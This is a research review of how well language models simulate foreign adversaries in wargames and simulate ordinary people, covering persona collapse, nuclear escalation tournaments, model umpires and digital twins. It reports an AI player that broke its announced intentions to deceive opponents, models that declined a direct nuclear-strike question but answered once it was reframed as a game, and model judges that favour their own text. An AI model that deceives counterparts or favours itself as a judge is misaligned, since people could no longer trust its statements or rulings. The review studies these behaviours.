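A small predictor trained on other matches forecast the opponent's moves with about a third of GPT-5.4's squared error, so the histories did contain useful information. GPT-5.4 could also do the calculation, since it produced almost exact probabilities in 52 of 54 cases when given the opponent's exact rules and starting state. But it lacked a way to recognise from a short history how an unfamiliar opponent was learning. The predictor had an advantage here because it had been trained on the same kinds of opponent.

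None of this shows projection. The researchers didn't check whether GPT-5.4's mistaken estimates resembled its own play, the samples were small, and the opponents were algorithms in a game with two moves.

Other models seem to struggle mainly with using the information they have. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. These probes are simple statistical models that read a language model's internal activity to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or secret card. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. In a repeated game with two moves, playing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games.

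A probe learns from the correct answers, so it may extract information that the language model cannot use. In the repeated game, a simple predictor given only the opponent's past moves was nearly as accurate as the probe. The models still played worse than that information allowed. Adding the probe's estimate to the prompt strongly affected their moves but didn't reliably improve their results, whereas true beliefs helped GPT-5.4. The models and games differed, so the contrast may not mean that newer models use such information better.

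Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models became worse at updating their estimates of the opponent as games went on. A Bayesian player changes its estimate as much as each new move warrants. The models' internal estimates followed this standard fairly well at first, but by the tenth round of the repeated game the agreement had fallen by more than half, and the later changes were too small. In a long wargame, a planning model of this kind might account for the rival's opening moves but underreact when the rival changed course.

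### Projection or weak inference?

In these studies, only Li and colleagues changed a model's own goals and checked whether its errors changed too, a test that distinguishes projection from weak inference. Researchers have also reported projection in simulated nuclear crises.

Weak inference probably makes projection more likely. Li and colleagues suggest that models use themselves as a guide to the opponent when the evidence is inconclusive. This fits their results, but they didn't vary the amount of evidence to see whether more of it reduced projection. They also propose making a model commit to a hypothesis about the other side before it sees its own points table, but they haven't tested this either.

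If the problem is weak inference, the operator can supply what intelligence officers know about the president's beliefs, as the hide-and-seek researchers did for GPT-5.4. If the problem is a habit from training, a longer briefing may help less, because the model could still interpret the new facts through its own outlook. A briefing also helps only if it describes the president's beliefs accurately. American analysts in 1962 would have told a model playing Khrushchev that he expected missiles in Cuba to outrage Americans, and the model would have repeated their mistake.

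The clearest sign that newer models do better is their low rate of leakage, a character's use of facts it couldn't know. Zhang found that in the main tests, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 used such facts at most one percentage point more often than guessing would explain. Size alone doesn't account for this, since leakage among the Qwen3.5 models rose from 14 points in a very small version to 83 points in one about eleven times larger.

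More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent projection. It cut leakage in Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 26 points to 3 in one condition, but made little difference to most of the open-weight models Zhang tested. In the gambling study, step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and expected value from 0.41 to 0.93, but raised their correlation with people's real choices only from 0.60 to 0.64. The model mostly used the extra reasoning to work out the rational choice, which people often don't make.

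It is unknown whether projection of goals has declined in the same way. Li and colleagues' 15-point gap can't be placed on a timeline without the name of the reader model, and none of these studies ran the same test on successive generations of models.

None of these experiments varies only whether the planner and the adversary share a model. Kim, like Long and Teplica, changed what the prompt said about the opponent. The hide-and-seek tests of belief inference used algorithms as opponents, and Li and colleagues always paired models from two different families in their negotiations. The model that read the negotiation transcripts showed similar amounts of projection with either family. If it belonged to one of the two, that would be weak evidence that reading text from its own family doesn't make this kind of projection worse, but Li and colleagues don't say whether it did.

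## Wargames with language-model players

In a wargame, a model has to act on its view of the opponent over several turns, which is closer to what a planner wants from a simulated adversary than answering questions about a transcript. Researchers have compared models' play with that of human experts in some of these games and asked specialists to judge others. But the crises are invented, so nobody can check a simulated rival's moves against those of the real one.

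### Expert teams and simulated teams

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison between language-model players and people. The later version of the paper has 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and its results replace those of an early version with 107 experts. The simulated teams ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which have all long been superseded.

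In the game, an American carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and the players advise the president as members of the US National Security Council. In the first move, they recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused militia casualties, and the players plan a response to a China that wants either to escalate or to keep the status quo. They can choose from 21 actions over the two moves, and the designers tried to ensure that none was clearly best.

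In each simulated game, one model received descriptions of six players, wrote their discussion and then stated the team's choices. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency of choice on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newest model resembled the experts least. A match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could have missed a moderate one.

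The models also switched from restraint to force more often than the human teams. Of the human teams that began with de-escalatory actions, 65% (plus or minus about 14 points) acted aggressively in the second move, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. Adding the president's priorities to the prompt made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation.

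In the simulated discussions, players made short statements, rarely disagreed and seldom responded to each other except to agree, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that players must reach agreement through discussion didn't improve the discussions. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that a single model writing every character in a social encounter produced less conflict than separate agents did. Even so, longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts.

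The convoy calculations left open how much a persona prompt changes the probabilities of a model's moves. For these three models, it seems to have changed them very little. The researchers described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, then as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in either move. This is persona collapse, in which a model plays much the same way whatever persona the prompt gives it. A planner who asked GPT-4 to play five different rivals might have seen much the same play from all five. But all these players were advising an American president with fixed priorities, so personality may have affected their moves less than it would have if they had played a foreign leader.

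For mirror-imaging, the main limitation is that the experts and the models both played Americans, while China's behaviour was scripted. A model that matched the experts perfectly would have shown only that it could play the planner's own side. The experiment didn't test whether a model could play China, which is the harder question Mather raised.

### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University ran an Arctic wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, played Russia. Its opponents were fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, escorted by ships from its Northern Fleet, in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. In each of five turns, the model produced one national decision, which a supervisor checked only for obvious errors. The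 attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then judged how realistic the model's decisions had been.

They recognised much of what the model did. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also began deniable underwater operations. At another point, it invented a legal basis for the Russian presence, and the allies argued over how to answer a claim that was false but sounded plausible. These moves gave the human players dilemmas, so a simulated adversary can be useful to practise against even when it runs on an old model.

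The simulation produced many of the moves short of open conflict, but the model's Russia was always measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat, took a disproportionate or emotional step, or used the coercive personal contact between leaders that the specialists associate with Russian crises. One specialist described Russian escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which was largely absent from the model's play. The simulated Russian forces also worked together smoothly, without the supply problems and bad internal reporting that often hamper the real ones.

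The prompt provides a simpler explanation for what looks like the projection of a cautious assistant's habits. It required the model to score its options and subtract a penalty for escalation, calculated from the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. NSI names this penalty as a likely cause, along with a tendency of language models to give rational, consensus-style answers. NSI did not run the game again without the penalty, or with another model and the same prompt, either of which would have helped to separate the two causes.

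The penalty may also reflect mirror-imaging by the designers. The specialists said that Russian leaders often care more about avoiding humiliation than about material costs and benefits, and that these leaders expect Western governments to back down. The prompt included neither idea. It gave the Putin regime the greatest weight but described it as an institution, with nothing about how Putin personally makes decisions. If the designers chose costs that would weigh heavily on a Western government, they built their own priorities into the adversary, and even a model that followed the prompt perfectly would have reproduced them.

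The judges could also be wrong, because they compared the model with their own picture of Russia. Kent's story about the former Communists who answered every question with impeccable Marxism shows that specialists can prefer a stereotype. Some of the judges' complaints are easier to check. The model justified a safety zone with a maritime convention that doesn't provide for one, and it offered Poland better terms on gas shipments that Russia doesn't make. A better-informed model or a fact-checker should reduce such errors, which come from a lack of knowledge.

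### The same premier, played by different models

NSI mainly suggests giving the model a profile of the leader, including their appetite for risk and likely triggers. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* used roughly this kind of profile in a tournament of simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 18 games against each other, and each played one against a copy of itself. These models are much newer than the ones Lamparth and colleagues tested, though their developers have since released stronger ones.

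Every game has the same two fictional leaders. President Alpha is cautious and deliberative and has the better nuclear forces. Premier Beta has the larger army, tolerates high risk and likes dramatic gestures. Each turn, both players assess the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announce an intention and choose an action, which need not match the announcement. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne numbered them from −95 to 1,000 for analysis but showed the models only the descriptions.

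Three of the games used the same scenario, in which allies are watching to see whether each leader backs down.

| Players | Highest action by either side | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850: threatening to destroy cities | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575: nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and its copy | 125: announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 40 |

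In the second game, GPT-5.2 played the president and Claude the premier. Claude used a tactical nuclear weapon while GPT-5.2 was still only talking about nuclear weapons, and Claude won. In the third, GPT-5.2 played both leaders, and its premier never went beyond talking about nuclear weapons in 40 turns. The scenario and the premier's profile were the same in both games. If GPT-5.2 had planned for the president and practised only against a copy of itself, it would never have faced a premier who used nuclear weapons.

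This is the closest any of the wargames comes to changing only the model that plays the adversary. But there was just one game of each kind, random accidents could make a nuclear-level move more extreme than the player intended, and there is no real premier to compare the portrayals against. Claude's may have been the less realistic one. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the tournament's 21 games, a rate with no parallel in real crises. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself.

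A model can still escalate when it plays against a copy of itself. Claude's game against itself reached the nuclear part of the ladder on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while Gemini's reached it on turn 1 and ended on turn 9. Payne suggests that Claude's copies escalated quickly because each believed the other's threats. However, the three games between copies used different scenarios, and Gemini's had a deadline, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference came from the models.

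*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), a larger study with a much simpler game, also found plenty of conflict. Players repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Each game seems to have used the same model for every player. Across four models, including GPT-5, 65% of the two-player games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first round. The share fell to 42.5% when players could send each other messages, and rose to 100% when they knew the game would last exactly ten rounds. In about half of the attacks in the basic game, only one player attacked, so two copies of a model often made opposite choices despite nearly identical instructions.

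Premier Beta's profile influenced what the models wrote. Gemini, for instance, described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". The profile's effect on what the models did is less clear. Payne reports that each model kept its distinctive style whichever leader it played, and treats this as evidence that the Cold War flavour of the profiles did not drive the results. This supports using the games to study how models differ, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants a model to play a particular premier. A paragraph about a reckless leader did not make GPT-5.2 play one, although newer models may no longer collapse as completely as GPT-4 did.

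A deadline changed GPT-5.2's play far more than the profile did. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against other models. When games ended at a fixed turn and the side behind on territory lost, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A planner who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have concluded that it couldn't play an aggressive adversary.

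### How well the models predicted each other

Because the players recorded a forecast every turn, Payne could compare what they expected with what the opponent did.

| Forecaster | Average error, in points | Average of actual minus predicted | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

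Payne considers the models generally accurate, but the scale makes them look better than they were. All of conventional war fits between 0 and 100, so a forecast can be within 50 points even if it predicts a return to pre-crisis positions and the other side instead raids across the border.

GPT-5.2, the most restrained player in open-ended games, tended to expect too little aggression from its opponents, and the volatile Gemini tended to expect too much. Projection would produce this pattern, but so would the difference in the opponents they faced. GPT-5.2 mostly played models that were more aggressive than itself, while Gemini often played GPT-5.2. If both had forecast the same average level of aggression every time, GPT-5.2's forecasts would have been too low and Gemini's too high. A fair test would have several models forecast the same opponent's moves.

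Payne also gives examples of projection from the models' written reasoning. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At nuclear signalling and beyond, it usually went further than it had announced. Payne reads this as deliberate deception that first built trust and then exploited it. GPT-5.2 attributed the gap to "poor self-calibration", writing that Claude either misjudged how others would see its choices or couldn't control its own escalation. In another game, GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude might be overestimating the effect of its nuclear signals, which were in fact the first step in a planned escalation. Payne concludes that GPT-5.2, which valued consistency and restraint, couldn't imagine an opponent choosing to break its word.

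GPT-5.2 did misread its opponent, and it lost the first of these games as a result, but Payne goes beyond the evidence in calling the misreading "pure projection". The player acting as president received an intelligence assessment that described the premier as erratic, and in a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 explicitly took that profile as a sign of "poorer calibration". It may have called Claude incompetent for the same reason. GPT-5.2 could also recognise deliberate escalation. On turn 19 of a game with Claude, it wrote that its opponent would jump rungs of the escalation ladder "when it suits them". The controlled negotiation test by Li and colleagues is much better evidence of projection.

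Some of the worst forecasts had a different cause. In two deadline games, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's past behavior for one turn too many. In one, it dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear threats as a bluff, partly because a nuclear war would be "economic suicide" for the other side. This resembles the American belief in 1998 that India would not sacrifice its economy for a nuclear test. But Gemini also had good evidence, since GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. As the deadline approached, GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes. In the other game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's earlier false alarms might hide a real attack, but it still forecast a much milder move than the one GPT-5.2 chose.

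### Where the escalation comes from

Researchers disagree about whether language models resort to nuclear weapons whatever the situation. If they do, a planner will see the same threat from every simulated rival.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a game between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first, the states tested weapons as a demonstration but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and Red and Blue fought a nuclear war.

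League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives, not the model's disposition. They admit that they ran each version too few times to settle the question. Their game also let players write their own moves, while players in the tournament chose from a list. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the objectives and the format of the moves.

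The tournament's design supports part of their argument. Its rules shifted territory towards whichever side had escalated further, so a player who made concessions would normally lose ground. In one scenario, both leaders were told that the side striking first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Given these incentives, it is hardly surprising that no model ever made a concession. But objectives can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 and Claude played the same premier in the same scenario very differently.

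For a planner, the first two versions of League and Dawson's game may matter more than the third. Their prompts gave Red no goals, so the model had to supply goals for both Red and Blue, and both states looked for a way out of the conflict. A real rival may have goals that neither the model nor the planner would choose in its place. Stating the rival's goals in the prompt solves this only if whoever writes the prompt knows them. American analysts, for example, would have wrongly given Sadat the goal of winning on the battlefield.

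The wording of the task can also affect whether a model answers. Several of the nine models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when the researchers asked directly, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. An operator who gets a peaceful answer therefore needs to check whether the model predicted that the rival would hold back or just avoided the subject.

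League and Dawson also found a failure unrelated to the model's own preferences. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation. Such an adversary could look very faithful in a replay of a famous war but be useless for predicting a leader who breaks with the past.

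### Whether models should play at all

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think games played only by language models rest on a category error. They see a wargame as a way to study how people think under pressure, including how teams argue and which intelligence they ignore. The discussion after a game is valuable because players can explain their reasoning. If models play every role, the game produces data about models, which tells us little about a war between governments run by people.

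Models' tendency to escalate may reflect the texts they learned from. The classic texts on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model that has learned from the public record may therefore expect every nuclear state to be more willing to use its weapons than it really is. This error differs from mirror-imaging because it would be copied from the adversary's own propaganda, but it would affect both sides of a simulation in the same way.

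Panda and Reddie would still use models to write scenarios, anticipate players' questions, search the notes afterwards, and help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. They say none of these uses requires a model to simulate human judgment, but the last one surely does, because a list of likely responses is a prediction about people. A model can omit the gunboats from that list as easily as it can when simulating a president.

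League and Dawson reply that the definition of a wargame should cover any decision-maker, because governments will increasingly decide with the help of AI. They add that knowing which models an adversary consults could help predict its decisions. If the rival president's staff consulted the same model as the planner, a copy of that model would predict the rival better than usual, at least for the part of the decision that the staff left to the model.

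The practical case for models is that human games are expensive and rare. As NSI points out, human red teams are hard to scale up and depend on which experts are available and what biases they bring. The developers of the wargaming system Snow Globe want to let people play open-ended games many times and see a range of outcomes. League and Dawson note that software can run hundreds of games in hours and record far more of the players' reasoning, though they accept that repetition won't remove a shared bias. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that wider access would bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy. That might happen if people bring their own ideas to the games, but if they all rely on one or two popular models to play the adversary, many games could contain rather few different adversaries.

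Specialists in AI are also divided. Matlin and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models were rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning. But a model could plan well for its own side and still play others badly, and Matlin's later position paper warned of "role collapse" and a "failure of strategic imagination". The simulated pacifists and sociopaths who made the same choices seem to be an example of role collapse, and the simulated Russia that never threatened anyone with nuclear weapons is perhaps an example of a failure of strategic imagination. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025), the professional wargamers Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar urge the defence community to be cautious about adding AI.

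Panda and Reddie are right that no game has shown a model predicting a foreign leader, but a planner can still benefit from a simulated adversary that doesn't act like the real one. The false legal claim in the Arctic game exposed a disagreement among the allies, whether or not Moscow would ever have made that claim, and people can judge such a weakness for themselves once they see it. When the simulated adversary finds nothing wrong with a plan, however, people have to trust that the model would have found any problem, and the games so far give little reason for that trust.

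### When the model is also the umpire

An adversary's move affects the plan only if the adjudicator allows it to succeed. Suppose the simulated rival sends gunboats, but the adjudicator rules that they arrive too late. The move counts towards coverage, but the convoy still gets through. If one model plans the convoy and makes the ruling, the same low estimate of the gunboats could influence both the plan and the ruling.

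Wargamers have long argued about how much freedom an umpire should have. Prussian officers in the 1820s settled results with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgment because the rules were too slow. Language models make this freer style easier to run. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College now uses them to create detailed scenarios for its students in a wargame inspired by that style.

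In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how much the umpire's freedom matters. He took 378 player actions from nine recorded games and kept the dice rolls fixed. Under strict rules, the player's estimate of success sets the number a 20-sided die must reach, with a small adjustment for the arguments listed for and against the action. A player who claims a 60% chance needs a 9 before the adjustment. In other versions, a language model could adjust the number within limits or choose it freely. Epstein then ran the same model again on the same actions and counted how many results changed.

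| Umpire | Results changed when it could adjust the rules | Results changed when it judged freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A free umpire reversed about one result in seven when it ruled a second time. Replacing Opus with Gemini added only about 3 percentage points to that, and nine games are too few to be sure of the difference. Most of the changes cancelled out in the overall success rate. A panel of four models disagreed with the strict rules on 40 actions, but successes rose by only 8. The individual changes still matter when a conclusion depends on a single event. One published finding from these games rested on just 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often the event occurred.

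Epstein's players followed a script, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model favours its own plans when it acts as umpire. Earlier research cited by Epstein gives some reason to expect this. Language-model judges preferred text they had written, and models that were better at recognising their own work showed a stronger preference. To test this in a wargame, a researcher could have several models umpire the same moves and check whether each model's moves succeed more often when that model makes the ruling.

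Fixed rules would remove such favouritism and make the results repeatable, but the planner's assumptions can still affect them. For example, in Epstein's strict version, a planning model that gives its own convoy a 90% chance of success needs to roll only a 3.

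## Simulated people compared with real people

A simulation of ordinary people is easier to check than one of a leader in an invented crisis, because real people answer surveys, take part in psychology experiments and complain to customer service. Researchers can ask a language model to play the same people in the same situations and count the differences. These comparisons measure how far a persona prompt can move a model away from its default behavior, although few of the people simulated resemble a hostile president.

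### How a persona prompt works and how researchers score it

A persona prompt adds text to the model's input without changing its weights. The model continues that text, so a description of an elderly farmer raises the probability of whatever the training text links with elderly farmers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes this in Bayesian terms. The model without a persona supplies the prior, the description is the evidence, and the answers reflect both. If the description has too little influence, every simulated person stays close to the model's default.

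Researchers can score persona fidelity by comparing averages, spread or individuals. For averages, they calculate

gap = |simulated average − real average| / real standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely answers spread. For spread, they divide the simulated standard deviation by the real one. A ratio below 1 means that the simulated people are too alike. For individuals, they pair each simulated person with the real person it imitates and calculate

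accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the paired answers) / (length of the scale).

They also calculate the correlation between the paired answers, which shows whether people who give higher answers than others have simulated versions that do the same.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compare whole distributions instead. In its basic form, their score is

S = 100 × [1 − d(P, Q) / d(P, U)].

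P is the share of real people who choose each option, Q is the model's prediction of those shares, and U gives every option an equal share. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one only as accurate as equal shares scores 0.

Suppose 100 officers in the rival's navy each choose a response to the convoy, from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (open fire). Ninety choose 2, a radio warning, and ten choose 10, so the average is 2.8. In simulation A, 80 simulated officers choose 3 and 20 choose 2, which also averages 2.8. The simulated versions of the ten real officers who would open fire all choose 3. In simulation B, all 100 simulated officers choose 2.

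| Measure | Perfect result | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between averages | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ratio of spreads | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Individual accuracy | 1 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.17 | Undefined, since the answers don't vary |
| SimBench score | 100 | 2 | 88 |
| Officers who open fire | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Simulation A matches the average exactly, and simulation B scores very well on accuracy and on SimBench, but no simulated officer opens fire in either. Most of these measures count every officer equally, so leaving out one in ten barely changes the scores, even if that tenth decides whether the convoy survives. The ratio of spreads reveals the problem in both simulations, but it doesn't show which answers are missing.

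### Surveys and experiments

Early results were mixed. Hu and colleagues count *Out of One, Many* (2023), in which Argyle and colleagues used language models to simulate human samples, among the promising ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues cite *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar and colleagues, as evidence that models reflect the opinions of wealthy and liberal groups.

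SimBench scores models' simulations of people on a common scale, using 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Hu and colleagues used it to test 45 models, all now superseded. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, which means its predictions were about 40% closer to the real answers than a guess that divides responses equally among the options. Ten models scored below zero, which means they did worse than that guess. Larger models did better, but longer reasoning made little difference and slightly lowered Claude's score.

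The models predicted stated opinions better than choices, such as which gamble people take or whom they would save in a moral dilemma, though a planner mostly needs to predict choices. They did worst on questionnaires about Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies, where even the leading models often scored below a guess that gives every answer an equal share. But GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so models don't fail on every outlook that a polite assistant would avoid.

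Models seem to do better at predicting how experiments turn out. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well. But a typical experiment compares the averages of two groups, and a model can predict that difference correctly without being able to imitate anyone in either group.

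Peng and colleagues used digital twins to test how well models imitate individuals. A digital twin is a model that receives one real person's past answers and then answers new questions as that person. Each twin received its person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The researchers then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and compared 1,784 people with their twins.

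| What the model received | Individual accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question, with no persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of about 75% is only about 12 percentage points better than random answers, which reach 63%. Giving the model hundreds of a person's own answers barely improved accuracy over giving it demographic facts. The personal answers did help the model rank people relative to one another, but the correlation is still only about as strong as that between height and intelligence.

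Earlier work on twins reported better results. In one study, twins built from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people predicted those people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. The study also reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues did, but it calculated the correlation across questions for each person, whereas they calculated it across people for each question. Some answers are popular with nearly everyone, so a model that predicts those answers will score well across questions even if it can't tell two people apart. A planner who wants to know how a particular president differs from other presidents needs the correlation across people.

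The twins were also more alike than the real people, with a smaller spread of answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found the same in a survey about trust in health care, where the simulated answers bunched around the middle of the scale.

A small spread isn't always a mistake, because when the evidence about a person is weak, the best single guess lies close to the average. A good forecaster's guesses will therefore also vary less than the real answers. But a simulation needs a realistic range of people, which a set of best guesses doesn't provide. The twins' average also missed the real one by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error to expect from a sample of ten people.

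The twins, which were simulated versions of real people, gave answers closer to the model's own defaults than to those of the people they imitated. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by an average of 0.252 from the real people's answers, but by only 0.175 from the answers the model gave with no persona. The twins' answers showed more trust, more willingness to pay taxes for health care, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than the real people's did. The twins also tended to answer correctly where people made mistakes.

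The twins did behave like people in a famous experiment on defaults, which tested the tendency to keep whatever option is already selected. The effect disappeared in a new experiment on defaults. The famous experiment was probably in the model's training data. A planner who checks a simulated president against a well-known crisis could be misled in the same way.

Peng and colleagues repeated the test with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and with a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained further on people's earlier answers. None of these models achieved a correlation above 0.232.

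### Groups described by outsiders

A persona prompt usually names a group, and much of the text that names a group comes from people outside it. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models pick up the outsiders' view. They collected free-text answers from 3,200 people, some writing as themselves and some imitating a member of another group. They then asked four models from 2023 to answer as members of 16 groups.

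For several groups, the models' answers resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than group members' own answers. When asked what life is like for someone with impaired vision, the model was significantly closer to sighted people's imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, it said that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. The effect was weaker or absent for other groups and questions, and it nearly disappeared when the task was judging whether a message was offensive.

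Researchers at Penn State report a similar result for somewhat later models, including GPT-4o. They asked more than 1,500 simulated people to describe themselves, and the models used stereotyped language about minority groups more often than real people from those groups did.

This is stereotyping rather than mirror-imaging. A simulated president may also be a stereotype if most of the text about the real one was written by foreign journalists and analysts. The simulation will seem accurate to planners who have read the same journalists.

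The models also made each group too uniform. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only about three of five possible positions. Wang and colleagues tried raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

Some groups are harder to simulate than others. In SimBench, naming a group's level of religious practice lowered the leading models' scores by 9.9 points on average, compared with 5.0 for political views and 1.2 for gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups disagree, so these drops are probably larger than usual. Still, a model that simulates devout survey respondents poorly may also be poor at simulating a leader who acts from religious conviction.

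### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Centaur simulates people through further training rather than a persona prompt. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Llama 3.1 70B further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people whose data had been held back, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychologists' specialised models.

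Centaur also reproduced some of the variety that persona prompts lose. In one learning task, some people plan ahead, others repeat what was rewarded, and many do a bit of both. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same mixture.

Critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took four tasks on which it did especially well and replaced the instructions with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur did not follow this instruction and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. It did better with the real instructions, so it used them to some extent, but it also relied on patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that general models not trained on people's choices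 came close to Centaur's results on one task when given a description of the task's structure.

A planner needs Centaur's predictions to hold up in new situations more than it needs Centaur to think like a person. Binz and colleagues report good results on several kinds of experiment that were missing from its training. However, Centaur scored only 8.5 on SimBench, while the ordinary assistant version of the same Llama model scored 16.6. Twins built on Centaur also did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1. Centaur also didn't follow an instruction to choose J, so it might not follow a persona prompt either.

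In an experiment with economic games, participants had to predict the choices of either other people or an artificial agent. Centaur, simulating the participants, predicted people's choices correctly 64% of the time and the agent's 35% of the time. Binz and colleagues count this as a success, because the real participants also found the agent harder to predict. But it is a drawback in planning, because the model copies people's difficulty in predicting opponents unlike themselves.

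### Villains

Many characters in novels lie, scheme and serve only themselves. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 model versions to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model listed the inconsistencies between each performance and the character's description, and a formula turned these into a score that started at 5 before deductions.

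| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop in score comes between the second and third levels, where characters go from well-meaning to selfish. Outright malice lowers the score only a little further. This is a problem for simulating adversaries, because many foreign leaders put their own survival in office first, and few are outright malicious.

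Among the villains' negative traits, models lost the most points on hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). They often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote it as a shouting match. GLM-4.6, which played villains best in the test, wrote a tense exchange in which the two characters probed each other for weaknesses. A simulated president with this fault would loudly threaten the convoy, when the real one would promise it safe passage and then seize it.

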